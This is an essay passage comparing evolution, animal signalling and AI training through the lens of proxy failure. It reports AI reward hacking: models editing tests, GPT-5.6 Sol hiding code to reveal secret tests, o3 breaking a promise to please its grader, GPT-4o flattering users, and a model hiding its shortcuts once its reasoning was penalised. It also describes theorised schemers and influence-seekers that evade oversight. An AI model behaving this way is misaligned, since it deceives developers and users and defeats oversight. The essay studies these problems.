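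In a commentary on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), the evolutionary biologist David Haig writes that natural selection does not "play games" and that fitness is not a proxy for anything else. We recognise fitness only after the fact, and what worked in the past is an imperfect guide to what will work next.

The large animals that take over a population and then die out don't game their environment, even though they do well in every generation until none are left. Their early success could mislead only a biologist who takes it as a forecast. Haig accepts that selection favours short-term advantages and doesn't guarantee that a lineage will last.

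The reply is that a training algorithm never makes a mistake by its own standard either. GenProg was set to favour versions that passed more tests, and it did exactly that. In another experiment, one version deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring code then gave that version and all the others full marks, because it had nothing left to compare them with. Without the researchers, this would just be a world where programs with full marks multiply. On this view, the result is a mistake only relative to what the researchers intended, and the process is no different from natural selection.

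Both sides agree that a score can be hacked only if there is a target outside it, but they disagree about whether this makes evolution and training different processes. Some experiments let us test whether it does, because we can describe the same event as a clever adaptation or as a cheat.

### Bacteria that ate the citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks of broth with a little glucose as food. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, so the bacteria have to multiply a hundredfold (between six and seven doublings) to keep up their numbers. The broth also contains citrate, which isn't meant as food because *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present.

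After 15 years of an *E. coli* evolution experiment, bacteria in one of twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate. Their descendants came to dominate that population and then diversified. According to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, none of the other eleven populations had done so after 30 years.

One could say that these bacteria got round the rules, since the small supply of glucose was supposed to limit their growth, or that they found a plentiful food none of their competitors was using. Lenski wanted to watch evolution happen, so for him the mutations were a discovery. But suppose a company had kept the same flasks to breed bacteria that grow more efficiently on glucose, and had judged them by how cloudy the broth became. The same mutations would have led the company to pick the wrong bacteria, because the citrate-eaters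 would have made the cloudiest broth.

Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, later studied how the citrate-eating bacteria evolved when citrate was their only food. In those flasks, the researchers expected the bacteria to eat citrate.

The other eleven populations missed an opportunity by leaving a large supply of food untouched for decades, but nothing fooled them.

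### A circuit that suited one piece of silicon

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit. He tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so that evolution could use any physical property of the silicon. The chip was a grid of small components whose functions and connections he could change from a computer. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 corner of the grid.

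The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock to time them, a task many people thought impossible. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson started with 50 random designs. He played each one five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and scored it with this formula:

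fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ΣV₁ − k₂ΣV₁₀ |

V₁ is the circuit's output voltage added up over one burst of the 1 kHz tone, and V₁₀ is the same sum for the 10 kHz tone. A design therefore scored well if its output differed greatly between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ gave a score of zero to any circuit that copied its input to its output. Thompson had added them to correct the score, because without them small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score and evolution got stuck on them.

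After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task without visible fault. It needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

Thompson then moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The previously best design lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was much hotter or colder.

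An engineer who wanted to put the design into thousands of telephones would say the score was misleading, because it measured performance on only one patch of one chip. Thompson wanted to find out what evolution could do with the physics of silicon, so for him the unconnected cells were a success. A biologist might call the circuit locally adapted and compare it to a fish that thrives in one hot spring but dies in the next, which nobody would accuse of cheating.

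To make such circuits useful to engineers, Thompson planned to test each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. What an engineer would call correcting the objective here is the same change a biologist would call changing the environment.

### Programs that played dead

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate. His organisms were programs that, as in Avida, ran faster and so copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. Lehman and colleagues explain that he wanted to separate this advantage from resistance to harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

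Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria changed the test inputs to resemble the ordinary ones, but copying rates kept rising because the programs now performed the tasks only some of the time. If performing a task doubles a program's copying rate, a program that always performs it will fail the test. One that performs it half the time has an even chance of passing, and if it passes, it copies itself about 1.5 times as fast as its parent on average. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

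This differs from the other two cases because the test gave a wrong measurement. The mutants copied themselves faster than it indicated. But this was an error only because Ofria was using the test to measure their speed. A hard frost kills growing plants and spares dormant seeds, which may later outgrow everything around them. No error has occurred there, because the frost isn't a measurement of how fast they grow.

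So the reply holds up in all three experiments. We can't tell from the course of events alone whether anything went wrong, and we also have to know what somebody was trying to achieve. But Lehman and colleagues compare Ofria's test to a predator and the programs' response to playing dead, and a predator, unlike a frost, can be harmed by being fooled. A cat that ignores a mouse playing dead loses a meal, whatever any person intended.

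### Signals that mislead other animals

Animals often have to rely on proxies. A female bird can't inspect a male's genes, so she judges him by his colours or his song. John and colleagues use the term *proxy failure* for cases where a proxy drifts away from the goal it stands for. They expect pressure towards proxy failure when success depends on the proxy and the proxy can be raised without serving the goal.

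John and colleagues take their main human example from Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government wanted fewer rats and paid a cent for each rat's tail. Soon people saw tailless rats running around the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. John and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen in nature, because neither of the two conditions requires anyone to cheat on purpose.

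Many female birds and fish prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring. The usual explanation is that the pigments take a lot of resources to acquire, or depend on a healthy metabolism, so the colour is a sign of a fit mate. But females can't always tell how a male produces his colour. Some male fish make a different pigment, which may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes a given amount of pigment look brighter.

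Newborn Virginia opossums must crawl to their mother's pouch and find a teat. One observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats, so at least five would die. A less healthy newborn that has put its growth into strong forelimbs can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly, even though the race seems to select healthy young.

Some primate mothers once relied on a hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal, and embryos to produce far more of it, including forms that stay in the blood longer. John and colleagues call this kind of race a "proxy treadmill".

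In these cases, the standard comes from past selection, not from a person's intention. If the preference for red spread because it led females to healthy mates, in Sober's terms there was selection *for* finding healthy mates. When a female chooses a sickly male with bright feathers, her preference isn't doing what it was selected for, and she may leave fewer descendants as a result. So gaming does occur in nature, but the male has gamed the female's way of choosing, not natural selection. Haig's position fits this distinction, since he did some of the research on embryos and their hormones but denies that fitness is a proxy.

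Natural selection can also correct such failures without anyone reviewing the proxy, because it acts against females whose preferences mislead them. In another commentary, Keith Harris argues that the outcome depends on how quickly the females' preferences, the males' investment in the signal, and the burden of producing it change. If preferences change fastest and the burden stays high, females can come to ignore an inflated signal. If the burden falls faster than males increase their investment, it no longer keeps the signal reliable. Harris offers this as a way to compare existing models and says a fuller model could give more precise conditions.

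### Which goal the proxy serves

John and colleagues admit that calling something a proxy failure requires attributing a goal to the system. They treat animals *as if* they had goals because this helps explain their behavior. Jonathan Bartlett objects in his commentary that they give no method for identifying those goals, so a researcher could invent a goal to suit the case.

Whether a peacock's long tail misleads a peahen depends on what the tail is supposed to predict. Suppose she has ten sons with a long-tailed mate, and five of them survive and attract four mates each. With a short-tailed mate, eight of her ten sons would survive and attract two mates each. Her sons would have 20 matings in total with the long-tailed father and 16 with the short-tailed one, so the long tail is a good guide to how many matings they will have, though a misleading one to whether they will survive.

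R. A. Fisher thought, roughly, that peacocks' long tails could persist because a peahen who preferred short ones would have sons whom other peahens found unattractive. If that is why the preference spread, the tail isn't a deceptive signal. In principle, then, the history of selection can settle what a proxy is for. In practice, biologists still disagree about how far they can assume animals' signals are honest.

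Bartlett prefers a test by the philosophers Mossio and Bich, under which a process has a goal if an organism spends energy on it and it helps keep the organism alive. The test works well for eating. It seems less suitable for a peahen's choice of mate, which does nothing to keep her alive.

Even when a trait's evolutionary history is clear, a person may have a different goal. Sweetness normally indicates that food contains energy. The artificial sweetener aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a tiny amount is enough and adds very few calories. By the standard set by evolution, its sweet taste is a false signal, but people choose aspartame because they want the taste without the calories, so by their own standard nothing has gone wrong.

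The brain similarly uses dopamine as a rough measure of what is worth pursuing. Many addictive drugs raise this signal directly, so the brain overvalues them and people may neglect their health. John and colleagues say that their account works whether the brain's goal is fitness or wellbeing. George Ainslie replies that the two can conflict, as when birth control improves people's lives but reduces the number of children they have. He would say that a drug has hijacked the reward system only if the preference it creates is temporary, as when an addict wants the drug tonight and regrets taking it tomorrow. By that standard, a couple who remain happy with using contraception have not made a mistake.

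John and colleagues also apply their scheme to natural selection as a whole, treating passing on genes as the goal and tasks such as finding food and attracting a mate as proxies for it. They say that "selfish" genes, such as those that get into more than their share of a mouse's sperm, have hacked the animal's reproduction by going straight to the actual goal. But if passing on genes is the goal, these genes have achieved it, though they harm the mice.

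A score can be wrong only where someone or something relies on it as a guide to something else. The wildlife charity relies on its loss this way, and a bird relies on a rival's song or a mate's colour. Natural selection and gradient descent don't use their scores as signs of anything else. An organism therefore can't succeed by faking its number of descendants, and gradient descent reduces a misleading loss just as it would a good one.

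## What the training of AI systems shows

Developers can rarely measure how far a score has drifted from its target, because if they could measure the target easily, they would usually train on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, who answered Sotala's objections to the evolutionary analogy, and his OpenAI colleagues Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. This let them measure the "true" score of any answer.

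### A learned reward and the standard it imitates

The large model, which the team called the "gold" model, had 6 billion weights. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these choices to serve as proxies for it. The team then used the proxies to improve a language model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

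The simplest of their methods is "best-of-*n*", where the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and his colleagues found that the gold score follows the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

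| Answers to choose from | Distance moved (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The team derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning required a slightly different formula but also produced a peak followed by a fall.

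Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. As the proxy score rises, the gold score then also rises, on average by half as much. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as extreme errors or features of an answer that the proxy consistently overrates.

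Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. They also found that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduces the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise this work and ask how much improvement a given amount of data can support. They conclude that it grows roughly as

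√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow.

The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, so each additional person adds less. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, and developers have no evidence about the rest. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Allowing a larger K without more data does not increase the gain and risks pushing the model past the peak.

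Aouad and colleagues tested this using a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the highest gold scores closely, even when they made about a third of the labels disagree with the gold model. For the smallest proxies, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slowly growing returns than for this exact curve.

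In both studies the gold standard was a reward model, so neither measured what people would have thought of the answers. The rise and fall still clearly resembles what happened in the dairy herds, where milk yield kept rising while fertility fell. There was no parallel in the flask of bacteria, because strain B's growth wasn't a proxy for anything else.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

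Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If one change gives ratings a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.65. If two such changes give ratings half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Developers who tested each change separately would see no problem.

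In its first statement on the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone who asks whether to send his brother a furious letter may give a thumbs-up to an answer that tells him to send it. He may regret the letter a week later, after his rating has already become part of the training.

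Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But this test relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it was likely to miss what the reward had missed. OpenAI's other measurements also looked good, but none of those required for release tracked flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

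The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. USDA took 32 years to add fertility to its index. This supports the breeding view's claim that developers can correct mistakes much faster than breeders. It also shows that they can have the evidence they need and discount it because it isn't a number. (OpenAI gives no figures for how much more the model flattered people, and describes its explanation as an early assessment.)

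### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The accompanying safety report gives the figures, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

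The model took 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run, and 36.4 per cent by the end. Features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common, while words connected with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, so someone who counted only those words would have thought that the problem had more than halved. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

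In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. But both experiments were small, and the run with the penalty wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

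The model didn't need to plan any of this. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and the penalty takes away 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions it. A shortcut that goes unmentioned then earns twice as much as one that is mentioned, so training makes it more common, as the replicator equation predicts. Ofria's digital organisms came to copy themselves slowly during his test for much the same reason. Google and Ofria had each penalised behaviour they could see, and that behaviour changed more than the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

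### Whose wishes a model follows

A model that scores well may be doing what its developers intended, or it may be doing whatever it predicts the grader (the automatic process that scores its work) will reward. The two look the same to developers as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Similarly, a breeder who wants white bears and a breeder who wants well-hidden bears will end up with identical herds until the snow melts.

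In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behavior follows what it believes its grader rewards. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and training manuals. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then compared how the two copies behaved.

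The team had tried changing a model's beliefs about one party's preferences at a time, but the model often assumed that the other parties agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must want it. Giving two parties conflicting preferences rules out that assumption. The team also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

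To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tests. They suspect its training hadn't fully worked.

They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

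| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar result. The team also used choices with no moral importance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tests, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The relative influence of those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

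Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests that graded its work. On short programming problems, one measure of the grader's influence on its style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the measure rose only from 2 to 15.

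Højmark and colleagues point out that they studied only one production run and used mostly short tasks, and that training on the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Still, *Why do models task game* supports their result with evidence from another model, finding that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depends on what it believes about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. But vigji found no sign of reward seeking in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning can probably produce this tendency, but it probably doesn't always do so.

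The tests also don't establish the late o3 model's ultimate goal. The model could have pursued reward for its own sake, or tried to satisfy the grader so that training wouldn't change some other goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* states that "we can't tell what it is" in reply to people who found the model's reasoning less worrying because they took the model for a simple reward seeker.

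Cheating on tests doesn't necessarily spread to everything else, either. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, when trained on many coding tasks that they could cheat on, learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned.

### Rewards from measured consequences

If written scores and human judges are so easily misled, developers could instead base rewards on what happens after an agent acts. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose these "grounded" rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows how it turned out, because an agent trained that way can't discover strategies better than those the expert appreciates.

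A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could come from exam results, and the reward for an agent working on global warming could come from carbon dioxide measurements. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report on consequences, such as how good a cake was when they ate it. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it.

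The essay's strongest example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. No expert had to understand the proofs or find them elegant. But the checker applies fixed rules that people wrote, so AlphaProof's success is evidence that learning by trial and error can work with a reliable score, not that designed scores are unnecessary.

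Silver and Sutton recognise that one fixed signal won't make an agent do whatever its users want. They suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit each user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, this network might base the agent's reward on a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. The agent would learn to improve those measurements while the network learned to satisfy the user, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

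Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. In *Foom & Doom 2* he expects that rewards that fail to specify what people want will "come roaring back" as a serious problem in future AI systems, because their reward functions will be written in code, not natural language. For example, a function that adds up steps would count those from a step counter strapped to a dog, though a person who hears "get me fitter" knows that they don't count.

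The user's satisfaction could correct that mistake if the user noticed the dog. But an agent can also influence satisfaction, and GPT-4o shows how easily. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals. OpenAI's users were rating real answers to their own questions, not predicting how good an answer would be for someone else, yet their ratings still rewarded flattery. Asking them a month later would have helped, but it would have slowed training, and most users might not have replied.

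Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix rewards that agents can cheat, since an agent that edits its tests isn't learning to program. They have less reason to fix a reward that produces a popular product with a harmful side effect, and they may not know it needs fixing.

Byrnes also points out, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, that a finished model that lies to a user isn't hacking a reward, because it normally receives none after training. Silver and Sutton's proposal would remove this distinction between training and use, because an agent that kept learning from experience would receive rewards throughout its working life. Any customer, patient or pupil would be part of its training environment, and might be harmed by a flaw in the reward before its developers discovered it.

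### Tests, money and health

Passing a test, making a profit and lowering someone's heart rate are real events, and whether they happened doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In this respect they seem similar to a wolf surviving or dying in its environment. Whether they are proxies depends on why somebody chose to reward them.

A computer determines whether a program passes its tests, but people write the tests to find out whether the program works. GenProg's empty list did pass its tests. Højmark and colleagues mention a more recent case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. After that, passing the tests was no longer good evidence that the model had solved the task.

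Health measurements can likewise improve without the person becoming healthier. Regular exercise lowers the resting heart rate, but so do beta blockers, which are heart drugs that don't improve fitness. Someone with headaches might truthfully report less pain after every dose of a painkiller while the headaches get worse over time, because taking painkillers too often can itself cause headaches.

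Profit is harder to classify, because a business that never makes any will eventually close. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent run its website and rewards it for each month's profit. The reward depends on what customers choose to buy, but the owners decided to count profit, and to count it monthly. If the agent earns £5,000 extra in March by selling faulty heaters, and refunds cost £8,000 in May, its March reward goes up but the owners lose £3,000 overall. Counting profit over the whole year would correct this, but it would still leave out the harm to a customer who burned her hand and never complained.

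Grounding a reward therefore removes errors in the judge's forecast but not errors in choosing what to measure and when. How much it helps depends on how easily an agent can change the measurement without achieving the goal. The level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is much harder to fake than a rater's approval, though a deep recession would also lower emissions. Silver and Sutton's essay is a proposal and doesn't test money or health readings as rewards, so it doesn't show how often gaps between the measurement and the goal would matter.

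### Which views these results support

The breeding view is strongest on whether a score can be wrong. Gao's gold score and OpenAI's wish to benefit users were both standards outside the training process, and in both cases people could see that the training score had diverged from the standard. The o3 results count against the more hopeful version of this view, which treats a model's understanding of its developers as an advantage. Unlike the behavior of a bred dog, the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

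Google's accidental penalty fits the view that evolution and training are one process, since differences in reward are enough to explain which behaviour spread. The growing influence of o3's grader also fits the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues that varied training favours reward seeking, but it fits the argument from contraception less well. Humans did not come to want whatever increased their fitness, whereas o3 became more responsive to the grader that determined its reward. One likely reason is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, while a language model is trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins. The same equation can describe both outcomes because it doesn't specify which motives are available at the start.

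Sotala expected a constant criterion to shape an AI system more reliably than shifting criteria shaped humans. The o3 results suggest he may be right about reliability, but a model that reliably follows its grader can still behave in ways its developers don't want. These experiments do not directly test his claim that fitness is only a record, because all of them had a score built into the training.

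AlphaProof offers little support for Toffoli's view that a written objective leaves out what makes an environment productive, because it made its discoveries under fixed rules. To test his view, researchers would have to compare agents trained on a fixed score with agents whose opportunities depend on one another, as Soros and Stanley did in Chromaria.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* complicates all these comparisons. It finds that most of the safety-relevant traits in Gemini models seem to come from the initial training on text together with "supervised fine-tuning", in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to matter less. The researchers don't extend this to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Where it holds, a model's character depends more on what it copied than on which of its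 own attempts earned a reward, whereas wolves and dairy cows don't acquire their traits by imitating examples written for them.

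## When the designed objective is itself under selection

A high score in training doesn't guarantee that an AI model will last, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers decide which models to release and build on, customers decide which to use, and rivals imitate the successful ones. The rewards used in training are selected in a similar way, because developers tend to reuse a reward that led to a popular model and revise one that led to an embarrassment. So a designed objective operates inside a larger environment that no single person designed.

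### From behaviour to influence

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to work out which motives this combined process should favour. They define a "cognitive pattern" as any computation inside an AI that affects what it does, such as one that makes a robot reach for litter whenever it sees some. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the AI's behaviour in many situations.

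The model is a diagram of causes. For an agent that writes code, it runs roughly like this:

code → tests passed and a reward model's rating → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

"Deployment" is the period when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company. To predict how a pattern will fare, we work out which actions it makes more likely, then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's own influence.

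Suppose a task has 10 tests, but two contain mistakes, so a correct program fails them. The agent earns a point for each test it passes, plus up to 5 points from the reward model. A pattern that aims at correct code earns 8 points from the tests and perhaps 4 from the reward model, for a total of 12. A pattern that aims at reward adds special code to pass the two faulty tests, so it earns 10 points from the tests and the same 4 from the reward model, for a total of 14. Training therefore strengthens the pattern that aims at reward, although the developers wanted correct code.

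A pattern can also gain influence by aiming at something that merely shares a cause with reward, such as a high number in the file that logs rewards. Training strengthens the pattern if the agent raises that number by passing tests, but not if it edits the file, because editing the file doesn't change the reward used in training.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that could earn the highest possible reward. They use "motive" only to predict behaviour and make no claim about what an AI is like inside.

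| Family | Aim | Possible behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, influence in deployment, or something closely tied to them | Keep doing whatever earns reward or keeps them in use |
| Schemers | A distant result that influence would help them reach | Seek long-term power and evade oversight |
| Kludges | Many narrow things, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing users in another | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behaviour in training |

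All three can earn the same reward in training, so which one prevails depends on other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also many more possible distant goals than goals close to reward, which may favour schemers, though one reader objected that counting goals proves little unless we know which ones a network tends to learn. A schemer, however, has to work out that reward serves its distant goal, and a network might drop that extra step if training never requires it. These considerations conflict, so we can use the model to list the candidates but not to predict which will prevail.

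### Fitness-seekers

A reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. Mallen develops the idea in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* and describes other kinds. One cares only about the rewards that follow a single action, not about reward for the whole task. This kind might be safer because a single action is rarely enough to seize control, though Mallen warns that the AI could still collude across separate actions.

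An *influence-seeker* tries to keep shaping what the AI does in deployment, even if it gets less reward as a result. Developers could tell it apart from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer an AI control of its own reward inside an isolated system. In theory, a reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines so that it will stay in use.

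In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate models, 60 have the motives their developers intended, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. A test catches 27 of the reward-seekers and no other models. If the developers discard those 27, the share of models with unwanted motives falls from 40 per cent to 18 per cent. But influence-seekers now make up 10 of the 13 remaining models with unwanted motives, up from 10 of 40, so the unwanted motives that remain are harder to detect on average.

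Real tests could work less well than this because an AI may not believe the offer. If developers train against the results, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust such offers. Mallen thinks developers who keep finding misaligned models will have three bad options: release one anyway, train away the warning signs, or fall behind their rivals.

In this account, influence in deployment is more like leaving descendants than like reward, which is a proxy. A pattern that survives because its test results mislead the developers has still survived.

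Fitness-seekers could also do harm without hiding anything. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes "Potemkin work", in which AIs do well only where people can easily check the results. This would probably slow safety research more than work on new abilities, where researchers get quicker feedback on their mistakes.

### What the model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real AIs to have perfectly fit motives. Training can't reward a trick that a model never tries, and many current models probably finish training without discovering some hacks that would earn reward. A model that loses reward for a crude trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have worked. AIs that share written memories could also pass ideas to one another, much as people pass on culture.

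Mallen has since said that the model's most important omission is reflection, which might shape AIs' motives more than anything else. An AI that thinks about its goals may change them. An AI that cares only about reward on its current task has little reason to preserve that goal, but an AI with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to make sure that goal lasts. It is also unclear what "reward" would mean to an AI that had gained control of the whole reward process. The model may therefore be most useful for AIs whose motives stay roughly as training left them.

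### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Companies adapt AIs to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy the versions that do best. He expects this competition to favour selfish AIs. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule has every option the other has and more, so it will tend to make more money and attract imitators. Each company can gain by loosening its rules even if everyone ends up worse off, much as a population can evolve to extinction through changes that benefit individuals.

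Hendrycks adds that competition has already eroded some safety properties. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems taught themselves to play far better, but people understand much less about how they choose their moves. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, though it doesn't show that AIs have become more selfish.

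Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. His examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. This broad definition makes it easier to argue that selection favours selfishness, but harder to argue that selfishness is dangerous. For example, an accurate translation program could spread widely and put translators out of work without resisting anyone who tried to switch it off.

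The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Typical natural selection works on small, undirected changes in separate lines of descent, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from their rivals and, most importantly, choose what to keep with a purpose in mind. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears if AIs went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

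Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here, because competition largely determines what developers select. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with poor safety records and partly because of regulation.

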